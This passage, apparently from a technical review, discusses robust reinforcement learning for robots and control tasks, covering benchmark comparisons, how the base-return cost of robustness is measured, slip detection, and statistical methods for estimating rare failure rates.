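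The simulated scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The real robot walked six metres five times in each condition. The hard conditions were a 9 kg load, a slippery surface and a ramp onto foam.

| Policy | Simulation, familiar | Simulation, very unfamiliar | Real robot, normal floor | Real robot, hard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive only | 0.94 | 0.42 | 8.62 s | 2 of 15 |
| Robust only | 0.87 | 0.59 | 8.07 s | 12 of 15 |
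| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.58 | 7.95 s | 15 of 15 |

In simulation, GRAM scored 0.02 lower than the adaptive policy in familiar conditions and was about as robust as the robust policy. On the real floor, the adaptive policy was the slowest, because even a normal floor differs from the simulator. The difference between GRAM and the robust policy on that floor was within the variation between trials. On the slippery surface alone, GRAM succeeded in five of five trials, the robust policy in three and the adaptive policy in two. Many of the adaptive policy's failures came when conditions changed during a trial, such as when the robot first stepped onto the foam.

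Queeney and colleagues tried a simpler design that trains two separate policies and switches when uncertainty is high. It scored only 0.41 in very unfamiliar conditions, no better than the adaptive policy alone. GRAM alternates between ordinary and adversarial training within the same episode. When the researchers kept the two in separate episodes, its score fell to 0.46, so the robot apparently needs to practise changing from one way of walking to the other.

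A robot can also respond to a specific condition without becoming generally cautious. The humanoid in *GM-Loco* (2026) estimates how firm the ground is as it walks. In simulation, it lifts its feet about 9 cm on firm ground and up to 16 cm on soft sand. On real sand, it kept its feet clear of the surface, while a standard policy repeatedly dragged them.

### Detection delay and false alarms

How much a robot gains from inference depends on how early it notices the change. In *SlipSense*, Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) put force and motion sensors in the foot of a real four-legged robot and trained a network to reproduce the readings from steps without slips. The network flags a slip when it can't accurately reproduce the last 50 milliseconds of readings. On a floor with a lubricated patch, it classified 85.9 percent of steps correctly, compared with 69.3 percent for a detector based on estimated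 foot speed.

The new sensor also caught slips earlier, at least in the best cases. The 30 smallest slips it detected averaged 24 mm, compared with 81 mm for the older detector. The overall accuracy figure doesn't separate missed slips from false alarms, which have very different consequences on a slippery floor. The detector is not yet connected to the robot's controller, so it is unknown how many falls the earlier warning would prevent.

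*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander whose behaviour changes a third of the way through the episode. Each detector's score is the chance that it gives a higher reading after the change than at the same point in a normal flight, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detector, which compares each movement with a learned prediction, scored 0.927 when all movements changed abruptly and 0.869 when the change was gradual. It scored 0.636 when the change appeared only while the main engine was firing.

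Ice is often hard to detect early, because a car may feel normal until it brakes or turns. Better detectors can shorten the delay somewhat. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility*, a detector based on forward prediction responded sooner than a more elaborate one, with no significant difference in false alarms. But any detector has little evidence to use before the driver brakes or turns.

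## How the cost of robustness is measured and what benchmarks report

Action-robust training usually raised the return in undisturbed environments in Tessler and colleagues' tests, but lowered it in Nie and colleagues' retest. This is probably in part because the two teams compared it with different standard algorithms.

The choice matters because nobody knows the best possible policy for the base environment in a realistic task. Researchers therefore measure the cost of robustness against an ordinary policy trained there:

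measured cost = base return of the ordinary policy − base return of the robust policy

If the ordinary policy scores 500 points below the best one, the measured cost is 500 points too low. The measured cost can be negative, as it was for ActivePLR in Arizona weather.

### A matched ordinary policy

Researchers should give the ordinary policy the same learning algorithm and network as the robust one and tune it just as carefully. Uneven tuning can hide a loss of return in the base environment even if every setting is equally good, because the best of several runs beats a typical run by luck. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 200 points, the best of ten runs is on average about 310 points above the mean. A researcher who compares the best of ten robust runs with a single ordinary run would therefore miss a loss of 300 points. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing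 settings on one set of runs and reporting results from new runs.

RobustRLlib, an October 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. They tested 14 robust and 6 ordinary methods in 220 altered conditions and scored them on a scale where 0 is roughly the return of a random policy and 100 is that of a strong reference policy.

| What the robust method changes | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average of all six ordinary methods |
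|---|---|---|
| Learning rule or inputs, online | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Training environment, online | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Learning rule or inputs, offline | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Training data, offline | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Learned model of the environment, offline | +2.5 | +9.8 |

The methods in the last row have the largest lead over the ordinary methods as a group, but most of that lead disappears when they are compared with the algorithm they build on. The 95 percent interval for the remaining gain runs from −0.3 to 4.9. The two columns cover slightly different sets of methods because some methods have no matching ordinary version. These gains are for altered conditions, but a mismatched comparison would distort base return in the same way.

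### Training time and repeated runs

Unequal training lengths can also hide a loss of performance in the base environment. In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues trained PPO for 2 million steps and ATLA, which trains PPO against an adversary that corrupts its observations, for about 5 million. They used these lengths because the original ATLA study did. If PPO was still improving after 2 million steps, part of ATLA's gain may come from longer training.

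Stopping training too early can make the performance lost to robustness look larger than it is. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained every method in *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, for 5 million steps. On a walking robot, ordinary TD3 improved quickly, while RARL, which trains against an adversary that pushes the robot, stabilized only towards the end. At 2 million steps, RARL would have looked much worse than TD3, but some of that gap would have been temporary.

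Training is also random, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds. Suppose that robust training lowers the average return in the base environment by 100 points and that returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 300. With five runs per method, the measured difference has a standard error of 190 points, and about 30 percent of such experiments would show an increase instead. Reducing the standard error to 50 points would take 72 runs per method. Testing each policy for more episodes doesn't help much, because most of this variation is between training runs.

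### Which conditions go into the score

A single average can hide the cost of robustness. If half of all test trips in the icy-road example are icy, driving slowly averages 5.0 and driving fast averages −40, so the slow policy scores 45 points higher on average. This average doesn't show that the slow policy scores 4 points lower than the fast one on every dry trip.

This problem is unusually severe for the average return in RRLS, which covers an evenly spaced grid of environments, often with the base environment near the edge. For the four-legged Ant, the normal masses of the torso and two of its leg parts are 0.33, 0.04 and 0.06, but each can rise to 3.0. Almost every test robot is therefore heavier than the normal one, and some have leg parts 50 or 75 times as heavy. A policy could do badly on the normal Ant and still have an excellent average.

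*RoAd-RL* (2026) includes the drop in return among its measures for attacks on observations. The drop is the difference between a policy's return without disturbance and its return with it, so a car that crawls on every surface shows no drop even though it performs poorly. Researchers therefore need to report the two returns separately.

Benchmark results also depend on how the score treats failed runs. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, tested controllers that balance a pole on a cart and divided each run's total reward by its length. Under some strong disturbances, the algorithm SAC scored better than the other algorithms because it dropped the pole quickly and the average covered only the few steps before that. Penalizing a failed run for the steps it never reached would remove this advantage.

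Worst-case scores can be too low because of sampling noise. Suppose a grid contains 1,000 environments that are all equally hard, and a researcher runs five episodes in each. If the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 300 points, the lowest of the 1,000 averages will be about 435 points below the true value. Rerunning the apparent worst environment with new episodes corrects this error. A coarse grid can cause the opposite error by missing the worst environment.

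Some test conditions should be new to every policy. Chen and colleagues trained one of their methods, domain randomisation with SAC, on robots whose gravity, body proportions and motor strength varied by up to 10 percent. The mildest tests changed these quantities by exactly 10 percent, so they repeated conditions from training. The hardest tests changed them by 40 percent, so they better measure how the policy handles unfamiliar conditions.

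### What 300 clean trials rule out

Base return is fairly easy to measure, because every ordinary episode contributes to it. Rare failures often don't appear in a test at all. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

95 percent upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

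The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

300 trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above 1 percent, and a single failure raises that bound to about 1.6 percent. The first two rows correspond to the number of episodes per condition in Chen and colleagues' standard tests and in their tests of simulated humanoids and robot arms. Those numbers are reasonable for comparing average returns but far too small for certifying safety.

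On roads where 1 percent of trips are icy, a car that always drives fast has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 trips without meeting ice. A designer learns much more from the same effort by testing on ice directly. After 300 icy trips without a crash, the chance of crashing on an icy trip is at most about 1 percent, so icy crashes happen on at most about one in 10,000 of all trips. Ordinary driving would need about 30,000 trips to include 300 icy ones. This calculation depends on knowing how common ice is and on the test ice being as slippery as ice on real roads.

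The trials must also be independent and must all test the same policy. For failures that depend on the weather, 300 drives in one dry week are closer to one trial than to 300, because they share the same weather. If a company trains five policies and installs one, running 20 episodes without a failure on each gives only 20 trials of the installed policy.

### Making failures common in tests

Measuring a failure rate takes far more trials than putting a ceiling on it. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of ordinary simulations needed to estimate a failure probability μ with relative error ε:

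N = (1 − μ) / (μ × ε²)

Estimating a failure rate with an error of 10 percent requires about 10 million trips if the failure occurs once in 100,000 trips, and about 100 billion if it occurs once in a billion.

Importance sampling can reduce these numbers in testing as it does in training. Suppose an altered simulator makes every kind of failure 50,000 times as likely, so that half of all trips fail instead of one in 100,000. Each failure then counts as 1/50,000 of a failure, and 100 trips are enough to estimate the failure rate with an error of 10 percent.

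The difficulty is to find such a simulator without knowing in advance how the policy fails. Adaptive importance sampling finds it gradually. In the version that Corso and colleagues build on, each round works as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of trips using the current probabilities for chance events, such as a pedestrian's movements.
2. Rank the trips by how close they came to failure and keep the worst share, even if none of them failed.
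3. Make the events in those trips more likely, using importance weights to account for how the simulator has already changed.
4. Repeat until the worst share consists of real failures.

The weighted results from all rounds give the failure rate. Corso and colleagues replace the fixed probabilities with a learned policy that picks events based on the current state. On a balancing task, this method used fewer samples than ordinary simulation and gave more accurate estimates.

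Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, update the probabilities at every step instead of after every batch. Their rule makes an event more likely if it brings the policy closer to failure:

new probability = natural probability × (chance of failure after the event) / (chance of failure before it)

The first test was a small grid where the agent fails in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes, for example by entering lava. Ordinary simulation needed 19,306 episodes to settle on an estimate, and the adaptive method needed 552, about one thirty-fifth as many. The adaptive episodes were longer, so the reduction in simulated steps was only about ninefold.

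The adaptive method saved many more episodes for a car turning left across another vehicle's path, where crashes occur 1.7 times in a million episodes. Ordinary simulation would need 1,762,193 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one crash. The adaptive method settled on an estimate after about 1,000 episodes by learning to make the other driver accelerate early in the encounter.

That estimate had a typical error of 3.1 crashes per million, which is larger than the true rate. It shows roughly how rare crashes are, but a designer could not use it to check whether a new policy had halved them. On a lunar lander that failed 1.3 times in 1,000, the adaptive estimates varied about three times as much as those from ordinary simulation. The method is therefore most useful for failures so rare that ordinary simulation would probably find none.

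Accelerated tests can also give false reassurance. In the left-turn task, a rival method produced many crashes but estimated a crash rate of almost zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it focused on a few ways of crashing and missed the rest. Corso and colleagues reduce this risk by combining several altered simulators and note that including the natural simulator limits how unreliable the estimate can become.

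### Base return and rankings in the earlier benchmarks

Benchmarks for robust methods seldom list base return, so it is hard to tell from them how much of it robust training gives up. Glossop's early comparison did include an undisturbed test, in which PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP (a version of RARL with several adversaries) performed about equally well. A version of PPO with an added safety layer did badly even in this test, because the layer could enforce only one of its two limits at a time. RARL and RAP therefore lost little or no base return on this simple task, but they did no better than PPO under most disturbances.

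Most of the other figures for base return come from studies of single methods. For example, in the building experiments, some methods lost base performance, while ActivePLR gained it. In the black-ice experiment, the test detected no loss of base performance for SAMPLR.

RRLS compares worst-case and average returns on five simulated robots. It uses TD3 as the ordinary method and trains it only in the base environment. M2TD3 trains against an adversary that picks the masses and friction for which the critic predicts the lowest return. NR-MDP is the form of action-robust training that blends the adversary's actions with the policy's. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs for three of the robots.

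| Method | Ant, worst | Ant, average | HalfCheetah, worst | HalfCheetah, average | Walker, worst | Walker, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 | 2,600 | −546 | 2,351 | 114 | 2,965 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 | 7,501 | 2,211 | 6,170 | 1,318 | 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 5,577 | 2,032 | 4,001 | 2,214 | 4,311 |
| RARL | 960 | 4,651 | −212 | 207 | 360 | 2,493 |
| NR-MDP | −745 | 4,198 | −819 | 1,389 | 16 | 1,501 |

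The ranking of methods depends on whether they are scored by average or worst-case performance. Domain randomisation had the highest average on all five robots, but M2TD3 had the best worst case on four of them. In a weighted average of the two scores, M2TD3 beats domain randomisation on Ant if the worst case gets more than about 45 percent of the weight, and on Walker if it gets more than about 25 percent. RARL beat TD3 in the worst case on every robot but had a lower average on three. Zouitine and colleagues conclude that robust algorithms can produce policies of little practical use.

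Some of these differences are within the noise. On Walker, the two best averages differ by 300 points, which is about one standard error. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 also had an advantage because they trained across the same range of masses and frictions as the tests. RARL and NR-MDP, in their standard form, train against pushes and altered actions instead.

Testing a policy only against its own adversary can be misleading. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP scored 10,990 in that test, but its average over the grid was 1,389 and its worst case was −819. If the adversary altered only the robot's actions and left its mass and friction normal, the policy's base return was probably high too. The grid average would then badly understate how well the policy performs in normal use.

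*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of more than sixty tasks. Its clearest figures show how fragile an ordinary policy can be. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 5,751 without disturbances. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut this to 3,790 when added to the robot's actions and to 901 when added to its observations. These losses are a reason to want robustness, but measuring its cost would require a robust policy's score without disturbances.

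Gu and colleagues also ran experiments with the disturbance present throughout training and testing. In one, a safe-learning algorithm called PCRPO did better with disturbances than without them, and they suggest that the right amount of disturbance in training may improve performance. The experiment doesn't measure how the policy trained with disturbances performs without them, though that policy would probably do well there too.

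*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes both suites as relatively new and not widely used. Many papers still use their own tests, so their results are hard to compare.

### Results from 2026

Chen and colleagues grouped their altered conditions into four levels of difficulty. Robust methods led ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the hardest, and both groups' scores fell as difficulty rose. This suggests that robust training helps most with moderate changes. A designer who gives up base return to prepare for an extreme heatwave may get less protection than tests on mild heat suggest. Chen and colleagues leave the base environment out of their averages and plot its scores without listing them, so the benchmark doesn't give a figure for how much base return is lost to robust training.

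A method's purpose also did not reliably predict which disturbances it handled best. Among the online methods, domain randomisation did best when the environment's dynamics changed, as intended, but also when the robot's actions were delayed. A version of ATLA designed for corrupted observations also did best when actions were disturbed.

Several changes at once were harder to handle than any single change. The strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their base scores on a hopping robot and on an arm that pushes an object. The size of the drop partly reflects how widely the conditions were varied. In the pushing task, the damping of the arm's joints ranged from one-fiftieth to 1,800 times its normal value.

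The tests on two simulated robots are the most informative for a designer because they score performance and safety separately. One robot is a humanoid that has to keep walking for 20 seconds when its actions arrive up to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest walking scores survived only about a quarter of these episodes.

The other robot is an arm that opens a drawer, and the tests go beyond the training range for friction, mass, damping and delay. Domain randomisation with PPO opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes, as did SPiDR. SPiDR limits a safety cost and becomes more cautious where its simulated models disagree, and it kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84 percent of episodes. Domain randomisation never kept the strain within the limit, because nothing in its training discouraged the arm from straining its joints as hard as it could.
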